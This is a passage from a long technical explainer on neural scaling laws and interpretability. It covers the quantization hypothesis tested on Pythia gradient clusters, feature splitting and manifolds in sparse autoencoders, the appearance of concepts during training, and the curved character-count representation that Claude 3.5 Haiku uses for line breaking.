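5. Sort the tokens with spectral clustering. This method treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network, computes a few coordinates for each token from the pattern of links, and then groups tokens with similar coordinates. The researcher decides how many groups there will be.

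For example, a model might have three parameters, and three tokens might have the gradients (3, 4, 0), (6, 8, 0) and (0, 0, 2). After normalisation the first two are both (0.6, 0.8, 0), so their similarity is 1. The third is at right angles to them, so its similarity to each is 0.5. Dividing the tokens into two groups by similarity puts the first two together and the third alone.

The method takes a lot of computing power, so Michaud and colleagues used only the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million non-embedding parameters. In their main example, they set the number of clusters to 400. Many, though not all, made sense to a human reader. One contained different numbers, each the correct continuation of a numerical sequence. Most of the others contained the same token repeated, but it usually appeared for a consistent reason.

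They also tried the method on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. The clusters included "time" after "Once upon a", the comma after an opening such as "A few moments later", and nouns that the story had already mentioned. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* is more critical, concluding that the results of this kind of search often don't correspond to interpretable skills.

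Even a sensible cluster may not be a quantum. Sorting each token into a single cluster assumes that the token is monogenic, but most of the Pythia curves looked polygenic. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption "likely unrealistic", and they chose low-loss tokens partly because they expected more of them to be monogenic. Because the researcher sets the number of clusters, the method would produce 400 clusters even if the behaviours varied continuously. The experiment also used only one Pythia model, so it can't show whether larger models keep the quanta of smaller ones.

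### How little the cluster sizes say about α

If the clusters are quanta, their sizes should reflect how often the model uses each one. The theory predicts that a plot of cluster size against rank, with the largest cluster first, will be a straight line on logarithmic axes. Its slope should be −(α+1), which is −1.08 if α = 0.083.

Nobody knows the right number of clusters, so Michaud and colleagues repeated the clustering with many different numbers. They measured the slope along the outer edge of the resulting curves, between ranks 100 and 1,000, and found it was about −1.24. They estimate an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which puts the result within the margin of error.

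But this margin of error leaves the scaling law very uncertain. A slope of −1.24 means that α = 0.24, and an uncertainty of 0.2 means that α could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the reducible loss would take about 5 times as many quanta if α = 0.44, about 18 times as many if α = 0.24, and more than 33 million times as many if α = 0.04. The range also includes 0.4, the value the experimenters chose for the parity task, where the loss falls far more steeply with size than in any language model.

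The true uncertainty may be larger. Michaud and colleagues tried QDG on a network trained on multitask sparse parity, where they knew the slope should be −1.4, and the method gave about −1.1. If it has the same bias on text, the real slope for Pythia would be around −1.5. When they simulated the clustering with random vectors in place of gradients, the errors were about 0.2.

The sample is also small. If the slope is −1.08 and the model has learned 1,000 quanta, a sample of 10,000 tokens should include about 12 for the hundredth quantum and only 1 for the thousandth. Michaud and colleagues measured the slope between these two ranks.

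A slope near −1 could also come from word frequencies. In ordinary text, these roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. Most of the clusters contain a single token repeated many times, so their sizes may partly reflect how common each token is. That would give a similar slope even if the model had no discrete skills.

The predicted slope of −1.08 is also uncertain, because the theory applies to the reducible loss, while the exponent of 0.083 describes the fall in the total average loss. At that exponent, making a model 100 times larger would reduce a loss of 3 units to about 2.05. If the floor is 1 unit, the reducible part falls from 2 to 1.05, which gives an exponent of 0.14 and a predicted slope of −1.14. The floor is hard to measure, and we can't determine from the clusters which slope is closer to the truth.

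### Skills that depend on other skills

Michaud has returned to the hypothesis since 2023. In a 2025 paper, he reported experiments on skills that depend on each other, a case the original theory leaves out. He also wrote an essay, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis* (2026). The language-model paper *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) cites that essay.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, changed the parity task so that several control bits can be on at once. The answer is the parity of all the task bits used by the subtasks whose control bits are on. In the earlier example, subtask 1 uses task bits 1 and 4, and subtask 2 uses bits 2 and 5. With the input 110 110100, both subtasks apply, so the answer is the parity of bits 1, 2, 4 and 5, which is 1 because three of them are ones. A network can also compute this in two stages, by working out the answer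 to each subtask (0 and 1) and then taking the parity of those answers.

The experiment used four simple subtasks of 4 bits each and a composite task that combined all four, for a total of 16 bits. When the training data contained equal shares of all five tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, and most of those 27 needed fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained only on the composite task learned it within 2 billion examples.

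The likely reason is that the network solves the task in two stages. Once it has learned the four simple parities, it only needs to find the parity of those four values. Without them, it would have to find the parity of 16 bits directly, which is exponentially harder. In line with this, networks with two hidden layers learned the composite task much faster than networks with one, and somewhat more reliably.

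Training only on composite examples made the composite task unlearnable in practice. If use frequency alone determined what a network learns first, this training should have made the task as easy to learn as possible. The skills can still be discrete, but the order in which a network learns them depends on which skills build on others as well as on how often each is useful. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark warn that the task is fairly contrived and that effects on real tasks may be weaker.

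They also looked at where the skills were stored by training networks on two separate groups of tasks, each with its own composite task, and then removing the neurons that mattered least for the first composite. After they had removed as many as they could and briefly retrained the network on the first composite, it could often still do some of the second. The two skills shared neurons, although they had no task bits in common. How much they shared varied a great deal with the random seed. So even when we know that two skills are separate, we can't assume that each has its own neurons.

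The best evidence about the order in which real language models learn skills comes from *What do Language Models Learn and When?*. The study covers 91 short tasks and nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Of the tasks, 53 are simple, such as changing "run" to "running" or putting a word in capitals, and 38 are composites, such as changing "run" to "RUNNING". For each model and task, the researchers recorded the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

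Different models learned tasks in a similar order. The correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Models learned copying first, and multistep arithmetic and more complex reasoning late. They mostly learned composite tasks after the component tasks.

This consistent order fits the idea of a Q Sequence, with dependencies added. But the consistency disappeared under a relative threshold, such as a given fraction of the model's own best accuracy. A fixed threshold partly measures difficulty. If every model finds arithmetic harder than copying, accuracy on arithmetic will pass 80% later in all of them, even if both accuracies climb gradually from the start. The tasks also give credit only for exact answers, so they are open to Schaeffer and colleagues' objection. The study is therefore better evidence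 for a common order than for discrete steps.

### Power laws without quanta

The loss can follow a smooth power law even if the network doesn't learn discrete skills. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan derived such a law from approximation theory in *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (2022). Suppose that the data lie on a surface with d dimensions and that the network approximates a smooth function on it by dividing the surface into small regions, each of which uses some parameters. Halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many regions, and therefore 2^d times as many parameters, which is about a thousand times as many when d = 10. The width therefore shrinks as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of parameters. If the error is a fixed power of the width, the loss follows a power law whose exponent is inversely proportional to d. A larger network of this kind represents the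 same function more finely everywhere, without acquiring anything new.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, attribute the power law to overlap between features. In weak superposition, one of two regimes in their toy model, the network represents only the most frequent features, without interference, and ignores the rest. How the loss scales then depends on the feature frequencies, and it follows a power law if they do. This is close to the quantisation hypothesis, because a larger network has room for more features.

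In strong superposition, the network represents every feature and the features interfere with each other. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared dot product of 1/m, so doubling the width roughly halves the interference. The loss is then inversely proportional to the width for a wide range of distributions of feature frequencies, including ones that don't follow a power law.

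"Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling" reports that four families of open language models show strong superposition and match its toy model's predictions. In strong superposition, a model represents all the features, but their representations overlap. If language models work this way, the features could still be discrete, but a model would not suddenly gain one at a particular size. Even small models would represent every feature imprecisely, and the precision would improve as models grew. This would also explain why the loss on most Pythia tokens improves gradually, without assuming that each token depends on many discrete skills. It would not explain the tokens whose loss drops abruptly, unless those drops are noise.

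Other theoretical work has given mixed support to the idea that power-law frequencies cause power-law scaling. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) lists several simple systems for which theorists have proved it, including associative memories and the multitask parity problem. The paper also cites Barkeshli and colleagues, who found power-law scaling on synthetic data, such as random walks on graphs, with no explicit power law.

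Their own theory covers only the effect of the amount of training data, and it starts from two measurable properties of text. First, the next token becomes easier to predict with more preceding text, and the gap between the uncertainty given the last n tokens and its minimum shrinks as n^(−γ). Second, the correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−β).

A model can exploit a correlation only if the training data reveal it. With P training tokens, the random error in an estimated correlation is about P^(−1/2), so correlations are detectable up to the distance at which n^(−β) equals P^(−1/2). This distance is P^(1/(2β)). If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, what remains of the reducible loss is the uncertainty that only more distant tokens could remove. Putting the distance into n^(−γ) gives

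reducible loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

For example, if β were 1, a model would need four times as much data to look twice as far back. Looking twice as far back would lower the reducible loss by about 20% with γ = 0.325, the value Cagnetta and colleagues measured on a collection of machine-written children's stories.

They compared the formula with transformers they trained from scratch on those stories and on Wikipedia articles. It matched the measured loss curves well, especially for models that could read longer passages. This is a stricter test than the one with the gradient clusters, because nothing in the formula is adjusted to fit the loss curve. But they had to estimate one of its inputs, γ, from the losses of trained models, because counting how often every long sequence occurs is impossible. Different model designs gave consistent values of γ.

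The theory doesn't involve skills, but it does have thresholds. A model can't benefit from tokens n positions back until the training set reaches a size proportional to n^(2β). Someone who believes in quanta could describe each increase in usable distance as a new batch of quanta becoming learnable with more data, and the exponent would be the same under either description.

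## Larger sparse autoencoders: new features or finer pieces of old ones

Researchers have to choose the number of latents in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), just as Michaud and colleagues had to choose the number of clusters for Pythia's gradients. But researchers can train SAEs of many sizes on the same model and compare them. If the model's features form a finite list, adding latents should eventually stop revealing new features, but if the features are continuous, larger SAEs could divide them into finer pieces indefinitely.

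### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list f with one number per latent, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

f = g(Wₑx + bₑ), x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

The function g is ReLU or something similar. Each latent has its own direction, which is one column of the matrix W_d, and its number in f sets how much of that direction goes into x̂. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise

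‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)

over a very large number of activation vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using many latents at once, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, an SAE with more latents than dimensions could reproduce x perfectly in countless ways, most of them meaningless to a human reader.

Ideally S would be the number of active latents, but a count changes in jumps and gives no gradient to train on. The usual substitute is the sum of the activations, called the L1 penalty. This penalises strong activations more, so the SAE tends to underestimate them. Training could also lower the penalty without reducing the number of active latents, by making the activations tiny and the directions very long, so researchers often fix the length of every direction at 1. A top-k SAE needs no L1 penalty because it keeps only the k largest activations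 on each input and sets the rest to zero.

After training, only a few latents are active on any input. In one SAE for GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, about 43 of the 24,576 latents are active on an average token. A researcher can label a latent by collecting the texts that activate it and finding what they have in common. The result looks like a list of discrete features, though most latents are zero because of the sparsity rule.

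### One base64 latent becomes three

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Some latents stopped activating during training, so the researchers periodically reset them to match activation vectors that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

The smallest SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string made up mostly of letters and digits. An SAE with 4,096 latents had three, which together covered roughly the same text. One responded more to letters, another more to digits, and the third to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The researchers worked out what the third did after noticing that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. An SAE with 16,384 latents had many more for base64. Bricken and colleagues call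 this feature splitting.

The model's predictions differed between the finer latents, so the divisions were not arbitrary. The digit latent, for example, did less to raise the probability of another digit, which makes sense because the tokeniser would normally have merged two adjacent digits into one token. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose raised the probability of words like "denominator", while a finer one for "the" in machine learning raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". One of the larger SAEs had more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts.

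Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features that an SAE of unlimited size would return. A smaller SAE would summarize that set, with one latent standing for a cluster of similar features. On this view, splitting should stop at some size. But some latents at one size both split and merged to form those at the next, so they didn't divide neatly like the branches of a tree.

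### Moving latents from one autoencoder to another

An ideal list of features would be unique, complete and made of units that don't break down any further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call such units canonical, and they describe two experiments testing whether SAEs produce them in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

The first method, called stitching, used eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with sizes doubling from 768 to 98,304 latents. It added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. The reconstruction error should fall if an added latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, and rise if the smaller SAE already has that information, because the combined SAE then counts it twice.

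Trying every combination would have taken too long, so they used the cosine similarity between directions as a shortcut. Latents whose closest match in the smaller SAE had a similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce its error when added to it, and those with closer matches tended to increase it. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) fell below 0.7. Adding all of them to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error is 18% lower than the smallest SAE's, so new information accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest comes from replacing old latents with finer versions.

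One of the new latents responds to "make sure". The closest directions in the smaller SAE have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent was active than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher.

Chance differences between training runs don't explain so many new latents, because when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of the latents had a match above 0.7. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which they cite, reported a similar finding: a larger SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. The 0.7 cutoff is less secure, since Google's model Gemma 2 2B needed a cutoff of 0.4.

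A larger SAE finds features that the smaller one missed and also splits features that the smaller one already had.

The second experiment tested whether the latents of a large SAE can be broken down. Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the directions of 49,152 latents instead of on activations. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

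To test whether such breakdowns made sense, they gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Some latents in large SAEs therefore seem to be combinations of the features that smaller SAEs find.

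However, the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. Many people were famous German scientists, so whatever is specific to Einstein may be in the other 45%. A meta-SAE is also an SAE, so it has the same weaknesses. The experiment is good evidence that the latents share parts, but it doesn't show that those parts are more basic in the model than the latents.

### How much of the splitting comes from the method

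Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" as two directions at right angles, and both are present at strength 1. An SAE with a latent for each has an L1 penalty of 2. An SAE with a single latent for "blue square", pointing halfway between the two directions, activates it at strength √2, so its penalty is about 1.41. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly. With three colours and three shapes, the combined version needs nine latents instead of six, so a small SAE may not have enough. A larger one does, and the L1 penalty favours learning combinations even if the model treats colour and shape as independent.

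Splitting is therefore weak evidence about the model. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that this kind of method "cannot help splitting hierarchies". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes an artificial case in which a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents scores better than the best dictionary of two. An SAE with fewer latents than there are features can reduce its error by merging features that tend to occur together, which the review calls hedging.

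Multitask sparse parity is useful here because the task limits how many meaningful features there can be. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports an experiment on networks with 64 hidden neurons that had learned three subtasks of four bits each. The SAEs ranged from half the size of the hidden layer to 16 times its size. When the sparsity penalty λ was at least 0.1, the number of features levelled off as the SAE grew. At 0.01, it was still rising at the largest size, and at 10 the penalty suppressed the features entirely. So even when the task limits the number of features, whether the count levels off depends on λ, which the researcher chooses.

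Nobody knows the right number of features for a language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) tested transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input, with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents. The number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to the number available, and a further check indicated that the growth came from splitting existing features rather than finding new ones. The paper's own method, which breaks down the model's parameters instead of its activations, used between 6,500 and 7,000 components no matter how many were available. We would expect this if the list of features is finite, but the number of components can also stop growing because the method's training objective discourages adding more.

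### Features that survive in every larger size

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, think that SAEs do converge. They assume that a finite list of features exists and work out how SAEs should behave if so. As long as an SAE can use the right number of latents on each input, a larger SAE should recover more of the list, starting with the most common features, and keep the ones that smaller SAEs found.

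Their proof guarantees much less than this. It guarantees recovery only for features that are each more common, by some constant factor, than all the features beyond the SAE's capacity combined. If feature frequencies fall as i^(−1.5), where i is the feature's rank, an SAE with 1,000 times as many latents is guaranteed to recover only 10 times as many features. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more features than the proof guarantees.

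To test the theory, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match of at least 0.7 in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, a standard method that also produces a list of directions, the figure was at most 15%.

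Peng and colleagues also found that some broad features disappear and then come back. As the SAE grew, its best latent for the prefix "a" got worse at detecting that prefix, then improved again at the largest sizes. The decline disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many latents per input as the largest ones. This suggests that a tight limit on active latents causes much of the splitting. That only partly fits the parity result, where weak sparsity produced endless splitting, so both too much and too little sparsity pressure can give misleading latents.

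The 70% figure is compatible with the 43% from GPT-2 because Peng and colleagues counted the small SAE's latents that survive in the larger one, while Leask and colleagues counted the large SAE's latents that are new. A larger SAE can keep most of the smaller one's latents and still add many new ones. But the 70% figure comes from embedding vectors, which summarise whole texts, and may not hold for a language model's internal activations, which change from token to token.

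### When common features absorb the latents

A feature that varies continuously raises a different problem. Even a perfect SAE has a limited number of latents, so using more of them to cover that feature finely may leave fewer for finding new ones. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) model how the latents are divided in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, using mathematics adapted from Ari Brill's theory of neural scaling.

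Suppose feature i occurs in a share pᵢ of the inputs, and the SAE spends nᵢ latents on it. Let L(nᵢ) be the loss that remains when the feature is present. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy directions at right angles. The total loss is then

p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + p₃L(n₃) + …, where n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + … = N,

and N is the total number of latents.

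If every feature is discrete, one latent is enough for each. The best use of N latents is then to represent the N most common features, so each additional latent represents a new feature. If the feature frequencies follow a power law, pᵢ ∝ i^(−(1+α)), the reducible loss falls as N^(−α). This is the same calculation as in the quantisation hypothesis, with features in place of quanta.

By contrast, an SAE can cover a circle with a few latents that are each active on a wide arc, or with many that are each active on a narrow one. When the researchers trained SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. To represent this gradual gain, suppose that L(n) = n^(−β) for every feature. If β is small, extra latents keep reducing the loss even when a feature already has many.

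With the best division of the budget, moving a latent from one feature to another can't reduce the loss. The last latent must therefore be worth the same amount wherever it goes. For feature i, it is worth about pᵢ · β · nᵢ^(−(1+β)). Setting this equal for all features gives

nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−(1+α)/(1+β)).

The rarest feature that the SAE finds is the one that gets about one latent. If β is greater than α, the share of latents going to common features shrinks as the SAE grows, and the number of features found, D, stays proportional to N. If β is less than α, the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however large the SAE becomes. In that case,

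D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

If α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the number of latents per feature falls as i^(−1.2) and D grows as N^(0.83), so an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only about 6.8 times as many features. By the time the SAE has found 100,000 features, it has about 5 million latents, and roughly a million of them represent the most common feature.

The loss falls as N^(−α) when larger SAEs find new features and as N^(−β) when they split old ones into finer pieces. Both are straight lines on logarithmic axes, so we can't tell from a smooth scaling curve whether an SAE is finding new features.

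The formula assumes that all features are equally hard to cover, which is unlikely. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath also simulated a case in which the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were discrete. With α = 0.5 and a much smaller β, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents went to that manifold.

### Are real autoencoders in the bad regime?

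Michaud, Gorton and McGrath leave this question open because nobody knows the values of α and β. They estimated α from how often latents activate in two public SAEs for Gemma 2. Plots of frequency against rank on logarithmic axes had slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, which they read as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the slope is −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative, which the model doesn't allow. They also warn that splitting and tiling may distort the frequencies. If features are the same as quanta, the scaling exponents of language models give another estimate of α, between 0.07 and 0.34.

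Experiments with SAEs trained on artificial manifolds gave estimates of β. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, which is below every positive estimate of α and would put SAEs in the bad regime. The damage could still be slight. An SAE with ten times as many latents would find 9.6 times as many features if α = 0.07, and about 6.1 times as many if α = 0.34.

A hollow sphere, though, implies that a feature always has the same strength, whereas strength probably varies in real activations. When the researchers let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. For a circle this means four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, since any point in the plane is a weighted sum of at most two of these. Training would then not push the SAE to use more latents on the circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath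 think this is probably the best argument that manifolds don't cause a serious problem.

They also looked for signs of tiling in real SAEs. If thousands of latents covered one small manifold, many of their directions would be nearly parallel. Few latents in the Gemma SAEs had such close neighbours. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour above 0.97 cosine similarity, but in the one they inspected, the neighbours were dead: they never activated across more than 250 million tokens. In an image model, a larger share of latents had very close neighbours, but these might be duplicates.

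Later evidence from a language model is less reassuring. For *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They studied concepts such as years, days of the week, colours and temperatures, which the model appears to represent along curves or surfaces. Moving the activations smoothly from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's output probabilities smoothly, so the points in between affect its behaviour.

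Reconstruction of each manifold kept improving well beyond two latents per dimension, so the SAEs were not using a small fixed group of latents for each one. For calendar years, many latents tracked the last digit, activating once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution, meaning that the latents partly divide the manifold between them and partly duplicate one another.

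Dilution shows that real SAEs can use more latents on a manifold than they need. Measuring β would require tracking the number of latents on each manifold across a wide range of SAE sizes, but Bhalla and colleagues used only two sizes, with 8 and 16 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions. Their results don't show whether the number of latents on a manifold would level off at a few dozen or grow to include most of a very large dictionary.

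### When do features appear in Pythia?

Researchers can also use an SAE of fixed size to detect features and compare them across models. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used one in *The Birth of Knowledge* to study when features for subjects such as physics and history appear in the Pythia models.

They built the detector from Pythia-12B at the end of its training. They ran the model on 26,074 questions from two multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the activation vector at the last token of each. On these vectors they trained a top-k SAE with 512 latents and k = 1, so only one latent could be active on each question. A language model then labelled each latent from ten questions that activated it, and used the label to guess which of ten further questions would activate it. The researchers kept a latent if its F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, was above 0.9. Since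 five of the ten further questions activated the latent, this allows one false alarm but no misses.

They matched a latent to a subject when the text embeddings of its label and the subject's name had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. This standard was loose enough that the three latents matched to history are labeled "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions", and one of the five matched to chemistry is labeled "Free Radicals and Psychoanalysis".

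The share of concepts a model activates seems to rise sharply at a threshold size. Among ten finished models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, those below 200 million activated fewer than 5% of the concepts. The share rose by 92.9 percentage points between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, to about 95%, and was above 98% in the largest models. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain capacity to store these concepts.

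They also followed Pythia-12B through 25 training checkpoints. Fewer than 3% of the concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share rose by 19.4 percentage points at step 5,000 and by 17.5 points between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It then fell by 31.8 points over the next 10,000 steps before rising by 55.9 points between steps 30,000 and 40,000. At the final step, 143,000, it was above 99%. Latents for physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy showed some activity from the first steps, while those for history, biology, chemistry and business showed none until about step 10,000.

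These numbers measure how well each model matches a detector made for the final 12-billion-parameter model, so a threshold in the detector may not correspond to one in the model. A latent can also be active when the model lacks the concept. For example, some physics latents were active after a handful of training steps, when the model could hardly have had a concept of physics.

The detector can also miss physics in a model that represents it along a direction the detector doesn't cover. To compare models of different sizes, Sawmya and colleagues rotated each smaller model's activations to match those of the 12-billion-parameter model as closely as possible. They then compared the similarities between pairs of questions in the two models. The correlation was 0.34 for the 14-million-parameter model and above 0.95 from 2.8 billion parameters upwards, with a sharp rise from 410 million onwards.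 The features seem to appear at the same sizes as this rise, so the jump in features may come partly from better alignment. On a second measure of overall similarity, even the smallest model scored above 0.90 out of 1, which would be odd if it lacked nearly all of the concepts.

Allowing only one latent to be active makes the result even more abrupt. Suppose the physics latent would have a strength of 3.0 on a physics question, but a general-purpose latent has a strength of 3.2 on every question. The detector then finds no physics. If the physics latent's strength rises by 10%, to 3.3, it becomes the active latent, and the detector finds physics. If the general-purpose latent had kept the latents for many subjects inactive, a small change in the model could make those subjects all seem to appear at once. All-or-nothing scoring makes abilities seem to appear suddenly in the same way.

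The temporary fall during training is another reason for caution. The model may have lost about a third of its concepts and then relearned them, but Sawmya and colleagues also suggest that it was reorganising its representations. They describe no rotation for the training checkpoints, so a feature that only changed direction would look like one the model had lost.

Training a separate detector on each model would be a better test. If the detector for Pythia-160M separated physics questions from history questions almost as well as the one for Pythia-410M, the jump would come from the original detector. If it did no better than chance, Pythia-160M would lack the feature, and testing model sizes between the two would show how abruptly it appears.

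## A language model that counts characters along a curve

When several latents of a sparse autoencoder cover neighbouring ranges of the same quantity, they may be separate features or pieces of one continuous feature. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, where the quantity is the number of characters since the last line break.

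### The line-breaking task

Source code, emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where such a line ends, a model needs the number of characters already in the line, the maximum line width and the length of the next word. The input contains only tokens of varying length, not these numbers.

In the paper's main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide, and the current line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51 characters, so the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit because it would bring the line to only 46 characters.

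Michaud and colleagues had already found this behaviour. One of the 400 clusters they made from the smallest Pythia model's gradients was for line breaks in fixed-width text, which made breaking lines a candidate for a discrete skill. Even if the skill is discrete, the model may represent the character count continuously.

Gurnee and colleagues tested Haiku on ordinary prose, replacing the original line breaks with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

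### How the count appears in the activations

The researchers started with 10 million latents from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers. They averaged each latent's activation at every character count and found ten that rose and fell smoothly with the count. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. At most counts, two of the ten were active, and the ranges were wider at higher counts.

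Because this overlap suggested a curve, the researchers averaged the residual stream at layer 2 over all tokens with the same count, which gave 150 vectors. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these vectors. In the first three components, the vectors trace something like a helix, and in the other three a more complex twist. The ten latents alone closely reproduce this curve, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

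The model's count is approximate. Probes that the researchers trained to read it after layer 1 had a typical error of about 5 characters.

Attention heads do most of the counting, and their outputs affect the count four times as much as those of the MLP layers. For about the first four tokens of a line, one head in the first layer attends only to the last line break, and its output favours counts of 5 to 20. By about the eighth token, it no longer attends to the line break, and its output favours a count of about 40. It also adjusts for tokens longer or shorter than average. Each counting head writes roughly along a single direction, but the sum of their outputs is a curve. Five heads in the first layer explain 93% of the variance in the count, and eleven heads in the first two layers explain 97%.

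### Why use a curve?

Suppose a model has to store counts from 1 to 150 as vectors of length at most 1. It could space them evenly along a line, give each count its own dimension, or place them around a circle at intervals of 2.4 degrees. It could also combine two circles, like the hands of a clock, with one going round five times as fast as the other:

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 5θ, sin 5θ)/√2.

| Code | Dimensions | Distance between neighbouring counts | Distance between counts 75 apart |
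|---|---|---|---|
| Line from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.013 | 1.01 |
| One circle | 2 | 0.042 | 2 |
| Two circles | 4 | 0.15 | 2 |
| One dimension per count | 150 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

If noise shifts a vector by 0.05 along the code, the error is nearly four counts on the line, about one on the circle and a third of a count on the two circles. Separate dimensions resist noise best, but they use up 150 dimensions, and 42 is then as far from 43 as from 117. A line could separate neighbouring counts better if the vectors were allowed to be much longer. But transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer, which would undo much of the benefit. (On closed circles, 150 is next to 1. A curve with two free ends, such as a helix, avoids this.)

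In the two-circle code, the cosine similarity between two counts falls from 0.99 when they are 1 apart to −0.10 when they are 15 apart, then rises to 0.65 when they are 30 apart, because the fast hand has completed a full turn. Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of rebound in Haiku and call it "ringing".

They also produced ringing in a simulation. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and made each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve. The researchers call such curves optimal, but only for the pattern of similarities they chose for the simulation. They didn't show that this shape gives a language model the lowest possible loss.

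### Comparing the count with the line width

Representing counts along a curve also lets a model compare two of them. An attention head compares the current token with earlier ones by multiplying their vectors by two matrices and taking dot products. At the line break that ends the previous line, Haiku represents that line's width along a similar curve, so a head can compare the width with the current count.

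With a one-dimensional code, the dot product would multiply the two numbers. A count of 42 and a width of 50 would give 2,100, and so would a count of 30 and a width of 70, even though the first line has 8 characters left and the second has 40.

On a circle, the head can rotate one of the vectors first. If each character takes up 2 degrees, a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. Suppose the head turns the count forward by 10 degrees. The dot product is then

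cos(2° × (width − count − 5)),

which is largest when five characters are left, whatever the line width.

Haiku has attention heads that compare the character count with the line width, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between the directions for count and width never exceeds about 0.25. After a boundary head's matrices transform these directions, the similarity is close to 1 when the width is slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends strongly to the line break as the line fills up.

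One head isn't enough, because its output can be about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku uses sets of about three heads with different offsets, and their combined output distinguishes cases that a single head can't.

Near its end, the model represents the number of characters left and the length of the next word along almost perpendicular directions. On a graph with one on each axis, a straight line separates the words that fit from those that don't. A classifier based on this geometry scored 0.91 on real text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

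### Testing the account

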